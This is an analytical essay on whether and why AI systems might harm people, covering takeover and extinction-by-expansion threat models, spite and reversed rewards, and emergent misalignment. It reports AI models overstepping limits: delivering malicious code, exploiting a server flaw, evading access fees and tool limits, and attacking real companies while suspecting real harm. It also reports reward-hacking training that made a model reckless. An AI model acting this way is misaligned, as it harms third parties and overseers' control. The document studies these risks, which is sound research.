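The team also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated challenges to find out whether the incident was a fluke. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and its main stated reason when it did not.

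| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
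| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but mostly because it found no workable way to do so, which is not reassuring if its successors are more capable. Astra's rate is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The low rates of the newer Claude models may be good news, but those models also suspected that they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5 did, which considered this in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at noticing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about this.

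### From useful harm to catastrophe

Disempowering humanity is much more extreme than blackmailing a fictional executive, and Thorstad doubts that AIs will be misaligned severely enough to do it. He criticizes an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so, that aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power until humanity has none left.

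Thorstad replies that such an argument needs the strongest of his three claims about power, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, to hold for a wide range of intelligent agents. He points out that very few people want to rule the world, partly because the idea doesn't appeal to them and not just because they expect to fail.

He also thinks the usual examples of misalignment prove little. A badly specified goal is most dangerous when developers have to write it into the system as a crude rule, but language models understand enough about morality to see what people meant. The agents that learned the wrong goal in training were mostly simple and had narrow experience, and he expects such mistakes to shrink as training gets broader.

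The replay of the Mythos 5 incident is a reason not to rely on an AI's moral understanding to prevent harm. Mythos 5 passed the kind of test that Thorstad gave GPT-4o, since it could say that the attack would harm real people, but it attacked anyway. This weakens one of Thorstad's reasons but doesn't refute his conclusion, because the victim was one programmer and nothing in the incident suggests that Mythos 5 would have accepted harm on a much larger scale.

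People worried about catastrophe also may not need a claim about a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's premise is only that some misaligned systems will seek power, and one sufficiently capable system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Thorstad could fairly answer that a worry about one unusual system can't rest on what most agents would find useful. It would need separate reasons to expect that system to exist and to think that people and better-behaved AIs couldn't stop it.

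The most serious difficulty for Thorstad, I think it is fair to say, lies in how much the required misalignment depends on the prize.

The weaker AI in the example above had a w of 0.001, the same weight that led an earlier AI to pay for the coolant pipe. Developers who watched the earlier AI do this would have seen little wrong, yet the weaker AI would kill a billion people to raise its chance of winning from 60% to 90%. This shows that rapid swamping, as Thorstad calls it, could stay hidden in ordinary work, but not that training is likely to produce it.

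People often have limits that they wouldn't cross for any gain, and an AI with such limits would not fit the formula. Anthropic designed its lethal scenario partly to look for these limits, and in most of the models it reported on, no such limit held. Claude Sonnet 3.7 never cancelled the emergency call, so a trained model can at least behave as if it has such a limit. The experiment involved a single fictional executive, so it can't settle whether that limit would hold if the model had much more to gain.

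## When would an AI harm people without meaning to?

An AI that has no rivals left and needs nothing from people has no reason to attack them. But they could still die if its industry grew large enough to take away the mild temperatures, farmland and sunlight they need. Redwood Research argues that if AIs with effectively all power had no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion.

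### How growing industry could kill everyone

In one hypothetical case, an AI's goal is to have as many power plants as possible, and it gives human welfare no weight. It builds factories that make robots, the robots build more factories, and its industry doubles in size every year.

Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so the heat from today's machines does little to the climate directly. After nine doublings the AI's industry would use about 10,000 terawatts, enough to warm the Earth's surface by roughly 6°C. After 14 it would give off more than twice as much heat as the sun supplies, and the average surface temperature would pass 100°C. (These are rough figures that ignore changes in the clouds and the air.)

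The AI could avoid most of this heat by running on solar panels, because the sunlight they catch would have warmed the ground anyway. But then it would have a reason to take farmland. It could put the panels in space instead, but enough of them around the sun would block its light and freeze the Earth. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks a wrecked climate is a much more plausible danger than blocked sunlight.

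The deaths don't help the AI in any of these cases. If everyone had already left Earth, it would build the same plants in the same places.

### Why an indifferent AI wouldn't leave the Earth alone

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would use even the biosphere, which holds a tiny part of the solar system's energy. The AI doesn't have to choose between the biosphere and other sources, such as the sun or asteroids, and will take anything that yields more energy than collecting it uses. In the formula, w is zero, so any positive g is enough for the AI to act.

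Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning the living things on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy the land receives from sunlight in a day. The extra energy would let the AI launch its space probes sooner and reach galaxies that later probes couldn't, because the universe is expanding. Even if the AI didn't burn the biosphere for fuel, the biosphere wouldn't survive if the AI then enclosed the sun.

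He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car arrived. Many of the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them around, and he thinks an AI that liked having people around would spare them too.

By Soares's own figure, burning all life on land would give the AI about as much energy as the same land receives from the sun in ten days. That gain is enough to doom people if w is exactly zero, but it is so small that a slight preference for keeping people alive might outweigh it. If the AI burns human bodies too, that part of the harm is arguably a means.

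### The price of sparing people

Christiano makes this reply, and so does Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's notes on the subject. Sparing people would mainly delay the AI, which would have to slow its expansion while it moved them into shelters or moved its industry off the Earth. Redwood Research estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually have.

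An invented example shows how little an AI could lose by waiting a month. Suppose it could reach 10 billion galaxies if it left now, and the expansion of the universe puts two of those out of reach each year. In a month it would lose a sixth of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion of the total.

Suppose the AI values the survival of everyone alive at a share W of everything it hopes to gain. It waits if W is larger than the share it would lose by waiting. For a patient AI with no rivals, a W of one part in 60 billion is just enough to make it wait.

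An AI that spares people might not spare the world they live in. Redwood Research thinks an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans but keep people alive in a shelter. It might also scan their brains and run them as computer programs, using perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Leaving the Earth intact would take more resources than either, though probably still less than a billionth of what the AI has.

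### When a little care isn't enough

According to Redwood Research, an AI that cares slightly about people might still let them die because it is impatient, is racing other AIs, or never gets round to helping.

An impatient AI values what it can have soon more than what it can have later. If it discounts the future by 5% a year, postponing all its plans by a month reduces their value to it by about 0.4%. Such an AI would need a W about 250 million times as large as the patient AI's.

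Suppose two equally large AIs are racing to expand, each doubling its industry every year, and will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one of them stops expanding for a month, its share falls from 50% to about 48.6%, so it loses about 3% of what it would have had.

| The AI's situation | What a month's delay costs, as a share of what it hopes to gain |
|---|---|
| Patient, no rivals | 1 part in 60 billion |
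| Discounts the future by 5% a year | 1 part in 240 |
| Racing an equal rival that doesn't stop | 1 part in 35 |

If both AIs stopped for the month, neither would lose share to the other. Two AIs that would each spare people if alone could still kill everyone because neither trusts the other to wait. Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AIs is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares doubts such conflicts would last long, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive lead quickly.

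Redwood Research points out that impatience in an AI also has an upside, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal that people offer it now.

Redwood Research also suggests that a W above one part in a thousand would probably overcome these obstacles. That seems slightly optimistic, because at exactly one in a thousand, an AI would accept the month's delay only if it discounted the future by less than about 1.2% a year, and it wouldn't stop in the race described above.

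The AI might also neglect people because they are such a low priority. People and organisations are bad at looking after things they care about only slightly, even when doing so takes few resources, because each thing needs some attention. Redwood Research finds it plausible but unlikely that an AI would understand that it cared about people and still never act on that concern.

One critic of Greenblatt's estimate sees a greater danger in long plans, which give an AI many chances to drop a weak preference. If keeping people alive took 100 separate decisions and the AI made each one correctly 95% of the time, it would get all of them right less than 1% of the time. This is too pessimistic if the AI can correct its lapses, but some lapses, such as letting the air get too hot for a week, could not be undone.

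### Would slight care turn into resources?

The same critic thinks an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily spend even a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the grocery money on apples.

Suppose the AI in the earlier power plant example can build one plant at each star, and each galaxy has 100 billion stars. If a month's delay loses it a sixth of a galaxy, it loses about 17 billion plants. The AI with w = 0.001, which provided the coolant pipe, values all 8 billion human lives as much as 8 million plants, so it would let everyone die rather than wait. For it to wait, w would have to be about 2, or two thousand times as large.

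Greenblatt replies that he means a different kind of care, in which the AI is willing to give up perhaps a billionth of its resources, even after it learns how rich it is. He accepts that an AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no reason to keep people alive. But humans often care about more than that. He thinks that even people with fairly utilitarian views, who judge acts by the total good they do, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

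Christiano also argues from human behaviour. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most societies would pay far more than that for many minor causes, such as protecting the environment or not killing strangers.

These comparisons show that minds can care in the way Greenblatt describes, but they are weaker evidence about AIs. People tend to get less out of each extra dollar as they grow richer, which makes generosity easier. An AI that wants plants without limit might value the last galaxy as much as the first. Greenblatt says his argument doesn't need the AI to lose interest in extra resources. That is right if the AI treats killing people as something to avoid in itself, however much it would gain, but we can't conclude that it will just because sparing people would take few resources.

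### Would an AI care even slightly?

Soares's main objection, which does not depend on this arithmetic, is that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts once it is extremely capable and has thought its goals through, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. A weak concern for people would probably get distorted, and the people now alive would probably not be what best satisfied it. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something roughly like humans, but he expects it to build an improved substitute for them, and he counts that as killing us.

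Christiano replies that preferences form messily, and that there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all.

Soares and Christiano are partly answering different questions. Soares's argument is strong against anyone who hopes to reliably make an AI care slightly about humans, since nobody knows how to do that. Christiano's argument needs only a fair chance that such care will appear without anyone knowing how to produce it. Greenblatt adds that humans give some weight to the wishes of other intelligent beings, although no one designed them to. But this is a single example, from a species that evolved to live in groups.

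Accidents could also leave an AI with small preferences that are bad for people. It might slightly prefer to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, or into a nature reserve with no people in it. If a billionth of its resources is enough to keep people alive, the same share would also be enough to act on one of these preferences.

An AI that doesn't care about people might still spare them because someone else would give it something in return. Redwood Research considers trade with aliens the AI might meet, and acausal trade, in which agents that can't communicate cooperate by predicting what the others would do. Soares agrees that an AI might sell stored copies of human minds to aliens, but he regards depending on the aliens' charity as giving up on the problem.

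### Unforeseen, ignored or judged worth the cost

So far the AI has known what its factories would do to people. Incidental harm can also come from an AI that doesn't know, and the three possibilities look like this in the river example:

- The harm is unforeseen if the AI has no idea that anyone drinks from the river. It leaves h out of its calculation, however much it cares about people.
- The harm is foreseen and ignored if the AI knows that people will die but has a w of zero.
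- The harm is foreseen but judged worth the cost if w is above zero and g is still larger than wh, as with the AI whose w was 0.00001.

If the AI already knows about the town, telling it about the town won't change what it does, but a larger town might. If the river supplied ten million people instead of 10,000, the AI with w = 0.00001 would count their deaths as equal to a hundred plants and pay for the pipe, while the indifferent AI would act as before.

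Indifference also makes unforeseen harm more likely, because an AI that doesn't care about people has no reason to find out whether it is hurting them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that 10,000 people drink from the river, and that building the pipe means giving up one plant. An AI with w = 0.001 would value their lives at ten plants, so discovering the danger in time would save it nine plants after subtracting the one for the pipe. Since the chance of danger is 1%, it would spend up to 0.09 plants on a survey. An AI with w = 0 would spend nothing on a survey, and might poison the town without knowing it existed.

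### A false tip and an unpaid fee

Current models already cause incidental harm on a small scale. In July 2026 Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them in October. They responded that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

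A false tip could waste detectives' time or raise a family's hopes, and neither would have helped the model with its task. The spam filter happened to work something like the removal test, since it prevented most of the harm and left the task just as complete. The model probably never considered who might read the form, which would make the harm unforeseen, though very easy to foresee.

The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own web tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

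Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes the database with a fee as belonging to a state agency. The model needed the data but didn't need the agency to lose money, since it would have got the same data if somebody else had paid the fee. Ignorance is a less convincing excuse here than with the police form, because a fee clearly shows that the owner doesn't want people to take the data for free.

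In most of the cases, Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". Rijo points out that Anthropic didn't publish how many incidents it found or how many records it reviewed, so the cases don't show how often this happens.

More serious incidents give better evidence about foresight. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of security exercises in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The instructions had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. The company found what it calls recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task, but the models differed in how they handled signs of danger:

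- An internal research model decided that it was on a copy of the internet, and stopped its attack when it realised that this was wrong. When Anthropic reran the exercise from points along the way, however, the model usually carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.
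- Claude Mythos 5, in an incident separate from the UK AISI one, said that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic edited the record to make this less believable, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still went on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

The first model's harm was closest to unforeseen. Opus 4.7 foresaw an attack on a real company but was mistaken about whether it had permission, a kind of ignorance the three degrees don't cover. Mythos 5 is the most worrying because it continued while acknowledging that people might get hurt. Its behaviour fits either a w of zero or a w too small to outweigh the task, but it did eventually stop, which suggests that something other than the task had some weight.

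Training can produce this willingness without teaching a model to want harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 sets of practice tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. In later simulations, the model broke out of the closed environment it was supposed to work in and attacked other organisations' systems to complete its tasks. It didn't misbehave to the same degree before this training. The comparison is good evidence that cheating in training is one cause of such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think it is the only one. The practice tasks rewarded high scores however the model got them, and it came to pursue success with too little regard for the damage it caused.

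## Why is hostility for its own sake usually judged unlikely?

The Anthropic model that learned to cheat on its practice tasks came to disregard the damage it caused, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it wanted to cause damage. Many writers on AI risk expect that far more powerful systems would also disregard harm rather than seek it. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says that AIs that have taken over are pretty unlikely to actively want to kill people, though he doesn't treat the chance as negligible.

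People give five main reasons for this view. Writers developed several of them before language models existed, with very different machines in mind.

### The number of possible goals

One argument compares hostility with all the other goals an AI could have:

1. There are vastly many possible final goals, and hardly any of them mention people.
2. We have no special reason to expect an AI's goal to be one of the few that do.
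3. So an AI is very unlikely to want people harmed, and just as unlikely to want them to flourish.

Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page from a reference site on AI alignment, applies this reasoning to fates worse than death. Most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us. Far fewer would lead it to keep people alive to suffer, because the AI would have to single out that outcome.

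Suppose it takes 200 yes-or-no choices to pick out human welfare from everything else an AI might value. If each were settled by a coin toss, an AI would end up with values about human welfare about once in 10⁶⁰ tries. One more toss would settle whether it wanted to raise human welfare or lower it, so hostility would be as unlikely to arise by chance as benevolence.

But developers don't make these choices at random. They work hard to get all 200 right, and if they succeed, the AI is one choice away from having the opposite goal. Arbital also points out that if V stands for everything humans value, an AI that maximizes V is very close in design to one that maximizes −V. In the formula U = G + wH, the difference is a minus sign in front of w. The argument from the number of goals is therefore weakest for the AIs that come closest to having good values.

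Arbital's solution is to keep a complete description of human values out of early AIs, especially the part about what people dread more than death. Reversing the AI's goals would then produce nothing worse than paperclips. Language models have already been trained on countless accounts of what people dread, so it is too late to do this with them. A commenter on the Arbital page also doubts that anything could learn what people value without learning what they consider bad.

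Still, an AI can know what hurts people without wanting to hurt them. A language model doesn't store w in a line of code, so a single error is less likely to reverse it than it would be in the AI that Arbital describes. Training might reverse it, though, if someone accidentally rewarded what they meant to penalize.

### People are everywhere in the training data

Greenblatt points out another problem with the argument's second premise. Humans feature prominently in an AI's training, so a misaligned AI might well end up with preferences about them in particular.

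In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that AIs won't adopt a concept as a goal just because their training data mention it. They regard doing so as a human quirk, perhaps related to peer pressure and our tribal ancestry. They add in a footnote that an AI that did pick up goals this way would care roughly as much about Hell as about Heaven, unless something biased it toward things people speak fondly of.

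If AIs' small preferences about people arose at random, slight hostility would be about as common as slight care. Anyone who hopes that AIs will come to care slightly about people by accident therefore needs a reason to expect a bias toward kindness. Language models probably have such a bias, because people mostly write about suffering as something to avoid and companies train their models to be helpful. This is a good reason to think hostility less likely than care, but it depends on how developers train these models, not on how many goals are possible.

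JDP's *varieties of doom* questions whether AI minds vary as much as the argument assumes. Large models trained on data about the same world learn to represent it so similarly that researchers can translate between different models' internal representations without matched examples. JDP thinks this undermines Yudkowsky's claim that two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia.

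In reply, a commenter quotes an OpenAI employee who says that repeating reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, gives a slightly different personality each time, even with the same data. JDP agrees that this stage converges less. So two models could share a concept of suffering and still differ in how much they mind it, as a nurse and a torturer do.

### What training rewards

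Training strengthens behaviour that earns reward, and hurting people doesn't in itself earn reward in ordinary tasks like answering questions and writing code. If an AI's goals come from what earned it reward, it isn't obvious how it would come to want harm for its own sake.

Known cases of AIs learning the wrong goal fit this argument fairly well. The agent that hoarded keys had learned in training to open chests with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at getting them right. In both cases, the AI learned something that had accompanied reward during training. An AI could come to want suffering in the same way only if suffering had accompanied reward.

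Hostility for its own sake might develop if hurting others was often a means to success. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically how a slightly mistaken reward can make an AI pursue a means and neglect the end. In an invented example, an AI earns 100 points for reaching its real goal but does so on only one step in a thousand, so it averages 0.1 points per step. If the reward mistakenly gives it one point for every step it spends on the means, it earns ten times as much by staying there and ignoring the goal.

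Few ordinary tasks involve hurting people as a means, but AIs are not trained only on ordinary tasks. Caplan finds it plausible that some AIs will be dangerously "un-nice", though only because he expects many governments to build them that way on purpose.

A related argument is that competition among AIs favours self-interest over malice, as natural selection often does. Male lions kill cubs fathered by rivals because the mothers will then mate again sooner, and a lion would benefit just as much if the cubs died painlessly.

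Competition favours self-interest more strongly when there are more competitors. Suppose 1,000 equal AI systems compete for customers, and developers copy whichever has the largest share of the market. A system that grows its own business by half increases its share by about 50%. If it instead destroys half of one rival's business, its share rises by only 0.05%, because the other competitors benefit as much as it does. With two systems, however, growing by half takes a system from 50% of the market to 60%, while halving its rival's business takes it to 67%.

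Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton warn in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that selecting agents by how well they do relative to others, as in such contests, could favour spite. They define spite as a final preference, at least under some conditions, for frustrating what others want. But a system could also win the two-sided contest by harming its rival purely as a means. Such competition makes harmful behaviour more likely, but whether the AI comes to value the harm itself depends on how it generalizes from its training.

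### Hatred without ancestors

People who get hit feel an urge to hit back, probably because this urge helped their ancestors deter attackers. An AI has no such ancestors, though it might work out that hitting back deters people. In that case, it would have no reason to hit back once nobody was left to deter. On this view, expecting an AI to hate is anthropomorphism, the mistake of projecting human psychology onto a machine.

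Macé and colleagues report that a general desire to do great harm to others is rare even in humans, but that a desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. They cite a review suggesting that people taking revenge don't consciously think about deterrence, and sometimes act in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Some religions have condemned sinners to eternal torment. If revenge evolved because it deterred attackers, then humans have come to want it for its own sake, though it began as a means of deterrence.

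Language models have no ancestors either, but they learn from text written by humans, who evolved. In *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural*, Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue that these models absorb the whole range of human dealings, from mutual aid to ultimatums and blackmail. Training on human feedback makes the cooperative patterns more prominent but doesn't remove the others. A model that has leverage over someone and faces a threat may therefore resort to ultimatums or blackmail, as people in that position often have.

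Learning from human writing explains instrumental harm better than it explains hatred. Sornette and colleagues treat blackmail as an extreme form of bargaining, and they don't consider adversarial intent the main risk from advanced AI. But human writing also contains much vengeance and hatred of outsiders, and it is hard to see why a model would absorb the bargaining but not these.

If models take after people, we should expect each motive to be roughly as common in them as it is in people. A wish to harm everyone would be rare, and a wish to punish wrongdoers would be more common. A vengeful AI might have no noticeable hostile preference until it decided that people had wronged it. The charge of anthropomorphism is weak here, because a system trained to predict human writing is one of the few machines we have good reason to expect human traits from.

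### Unnecessary does not mean unlikely

In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares say that if people rush to build smarter-than-human AI, it will most likely wipe out humanity in pursuit of something else. If indifference is enough for a catastrophe, we can consider AIs dangerous without assuming they will be hostile.

The point that AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility is a good answer to someone who dismisses the danger because a machine would have no reason to hate us. But it is no evidence that hostility is rare, just as the fact that faulty wiring can burn down a house is no evidence that arsonists are rare.

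Suppose that out of 100 powerful AIs, 50 are indifferent to people, 49 care about them and one is hostile, and that all the indifferent and hostile ones cause catastrophes. Hostility then accounts for one catastrophe in 51. If the indifferent AIs all spared people, perhaps because somebody paid them to, hostility would account for every remaining catastrophe, even though there would still be only one hostile AI. The argument from indifference is about hostility's share of the danger, which depends partly on how easily an AI might come to spare people, and that is still disputed.

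Hostility could also make a catastrophe worse. An indifferent AI has no reason of its own to keep anyone alive in pain, whereas a hostile one might. According to Arbital, fates worse than death are so bad that even tiny chances of them are worth avoiding.

### Would a hostile AI change its mind?

Greenblatt doubts that AIs will want to kill people, because a very capable AI would probably examine its own goals. A wish to harm the particular people who happen to be alive might seem oddly specific to it, and it might replace this wish with something more general.

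Soares likewise doubts that slight care for people would last. So anyone who counts on reflection to remove hatred has reason to worry that it would remove kindness too.

The best reply is that an AI would judge a change of goals by the goals it already has. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues illustrate this in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he knows he would then kill them, and he doesn't want people killed. A hostile AI would have a similar reason to refuse a pill that made it harmless. If its w were −0.001, it could predict that setting w to zero would leave more people unharmed, which would be a loss by its present goals. Macé and colleagues also expect agents to protect their preferences, and partly for that reason want developers to prevent spite during training.

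Reflection is more likely to remove an AI's hostility if the AI has conflicting motives and hasn't yet settled on what it wants. Reflection could also help if the hostility rests on a false belief, for example that people have wronged the AI.

But a more general goal might not be less harmful. An AI that found it arbitrary to hate only the people now alive could stop hating them, or it could start hating every mind that resembles theirs.

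### Which arguments apply to language models?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes objects to talk of picking a random mind, because minds don't appear out of nowhere. He says an AI could become highly capable either by imitating people, which he thinks is how today's language models get nearly all their abilities, or by searching for the actions that best achieve an objective, as many reinforcement learning agents do. He doesn't expect imitators to be ruthless by default, since most of the humans they copy aren't, but he does expect AIs that search for the best actions to be ruthless and to show "callous indifference" to whether anyone lives or dies.

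The argument from the number of possible goals and the charge of anthropomorphism both suit an AI whose objective has nothing to do with people, but neither works well for language models. The argument from what training rewards is the best reason to think that a language model won't want people harmed, as long as its developers don't reward it for hurting others. Human writing adds some support, because general malice is rare among the people whose words the models learn from. It is much harder to say whether reflection would help, since nobody has watched a very powerful AI revise its goals.

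This assessment could change as developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Byrnes expects a system that kept learning far beyond human knowledge to gradually lose the influence of the human text it started from. It would lose any vengefulness it had picked up from people, along with their decency, and indifference would again be the main worry. Inherited hostility may be more dangerous before then, in an AI that still has human motives but has become much better at acting on them.

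## How could training produce an AI that wants people harmed?

Ordinary training gives an AI little reason to value harm for its own sake, but some kinds of training might lead it to. Macé and colleagues describe four ways an AI could learn spite. Spite might help the AI bargain, or it might help the AI win contests. The AI might also copy spite from people, or generalize badly from a lesson that made sense in training. They argue from game theory and human behaviour, not from experiments on AI systems, so all four are hypotheses.

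### Spite as a bargaining advantage

Suppose two AIs want the same building site, which has room for five power plants. The first AI threatens to fight if the second takes the site. In a fight, the first AI would lose three plants and the second would lose eight, and the site wouldn't change hands. If the first AI cares only about its own plants, it won't fight after the second has taken the site, because it would lose three plants and gain nothing. The second AI knows this and takes the site.

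Now suppose the first AI is spiteful, and values each plant its rival loses at half a plant. In a fight, it would lose three plants and its rival would lose eight. The rival's loss is worth four plants to it, so it would fight. The second AI expects this and won't risk eight plants for a site worth five, so the spiteful AI gets the site without hurting anyone.

Developers who kept whichever AI built more plants would keep the spiteful one, and might never see it act spitefully. Macé and colleagues call this spite as a commitment device, because the preference commits the AI to carrying out a threat that would otherwise be a bluff. It works only if the rival can tell that the AI is spiteful. Otherwise the rival takes the site, and the spiteful AI loses three plants in a pointless fight. In the theoretical models they cite, selection doesn't favour such preferences when other agents can't observe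 them.

### Winning by making the other side lose

Spite can also pay without any bargaining. Suppose two AIs play a game in which each scores between one and six points at random, like the roll of a die. Developers copy the AI with the higher score and toss a coin if there is a tie. If S₁ and S₂ are the two scores, the first AI's chance of winning is

P(S₁ > S₂) + ½P(S₁ = S₂)

which comes to 50%. The chance rises if S₁ goes up, but it also rises if S₂ goes down.

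The first AI then discovers a move that lowers its own score by one point and its rival's by two. Its average score falls from 3.5 to 2.5, but its chance of winning rises to about 65%. If the developers had instead copied every AI that scored at least four, the same move would have cut its chance of being copied from 50% to 33%.

An AI trained on a game in which lowering a rival's score helps it win might learn to lower that score only when doing so helps. Or it might learn the simpler rule of lowering the score whenever it can. Both rules lead to the same play in this game, so the developers can't tell from the results which one the AI has learned. An AI with the simpler rule would go on hurting rivals even when it gained nothing, which would be terminal harm, meaning harm pursued as an end.

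An AI that is spiteful toward a rival program might still not be hostile toward people, since it could want the other player to lose without caring what happens to anyone outside the game. The spite is most likely to extend to people if they were among the players in training, or if the AI treats anyone who competes with it for resources as another player.

### Revenge, copied and exaggerated

Macé and colleagues point out that if an AI learns by imitating people who take revenge even when it does them no good, a wish for revenge may predict their behaviour better than self-interest does, and training will favour whatever predicts best. Human negotiators also tend to overestimate how much one side must lose for the other to gain. An AI that picked up this habit could treat ordinary dealings as contests.

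An AI might also copy hatred of outsiders, which is much more common among people than general malice and seems to have played a large role in genocides. Such an AI would be most dangerous if it came to think of humans as the outsiders.

Faulty generalization could make any of these preferences worse. Suppose AIs in training follow a policy of cooperating until one of them cheats, then punishing the cheater forever. If the threat works, no one cheats, so the punishment is never carried out. Training therefore never corrects it for being too harsh, and the AIs may keep a preference for endless punishment in a world where people do break rules.

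It is unclear whether such a preference would last. Macé and colleagues consider one sequence in which an AI starts with a mix of motives, some of which develop into a stable goal. By then it understands its training well enough to behave as its developers want, so that it can pursue the goal after they release it. If AIs develop this way, a little spite early on could matter a great deal. But the final goal might depend only on what the whole course of training rewards and which solutions it tends to find, in which case the early motives would have no lasting effect.

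### Reversed rewards

A single wrong plus or minus sign could also make an AI learn to want the opposite of what its developers value. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2016), Yampolskiy gives the example of a hacker who flips a plus to a minus, so that a system built to cure cancer tries to maximize the number of cases. He adds that a cosmic ray could flip the one bit that keeps an AI friendly, but considers this highly unlikely.

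*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, reports that a code change at OpenAI in 2019 accidentally reversed the sign of a reward. The researchers were training a language model to write text that human raters would like. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write that, in fluent English, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem only when it had finished.

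The accident is good evidence that a model trained on a reversed reward can keep its abilities, but weak evidence that such training produces hostility. The model learned to write one kind of text that raters disliked, and it probably had no wish to displease them. A wrong sign would make w negative only if the reward closely tracked human welfare and the AI came to value what the reward tracked.

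### AIs built to do harm

Yampolskiy's main concern is people who make a malevolent AI on purpose. He considers such an AI the most dangerous kind because its designer can include every flaw that others might introduce by mistake. A programmer, a tester or even a janitor with access to the system could also sabotage it. With Federico Pistono, he argued in *Unethical Research* (2016) that safety researchers should study how someone might build such an AI, much as computer security researchers study attacks.

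An AI built to kill would not necessarily want people dead. A military drone that attacks on command might value only obedience, in which case it would kill as a means of following orders and stop when the orders stopped. For an AI to want harm as an end, somebody would have to make harm itself its goal, as a member of a doomsday cult might.

Anyone who deliberately tried to train an AI to want people harmed would have the same trouble as a well-meaning developer, because nobody knows how to reliably give a very capable AI a chosen goal that lasts. But the malicious designer's job is easier, because an AI with a rough and slightly mistaken idea of human welfare could promote it poorly and still do enormous damage if it tried to reduce it.

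### Insecure code and talk of enslaving humans

The best evidence that training can produce malicious behaviour nobody intended comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they first reported in 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code for new requests more than 80% of the time.

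The model's behavior also changed outside coding. When the researchers asked for its philosophical thoughts, it said that AIs were superior and should enslave humans. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who said they'd had enough of their husband, and it sometimes praised Nazi ideology. On a set of selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

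Similar training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for the flaws, for example for use in teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the intent behind the answers, since putting flaws in someone's code looks malicious unless they asked for them.

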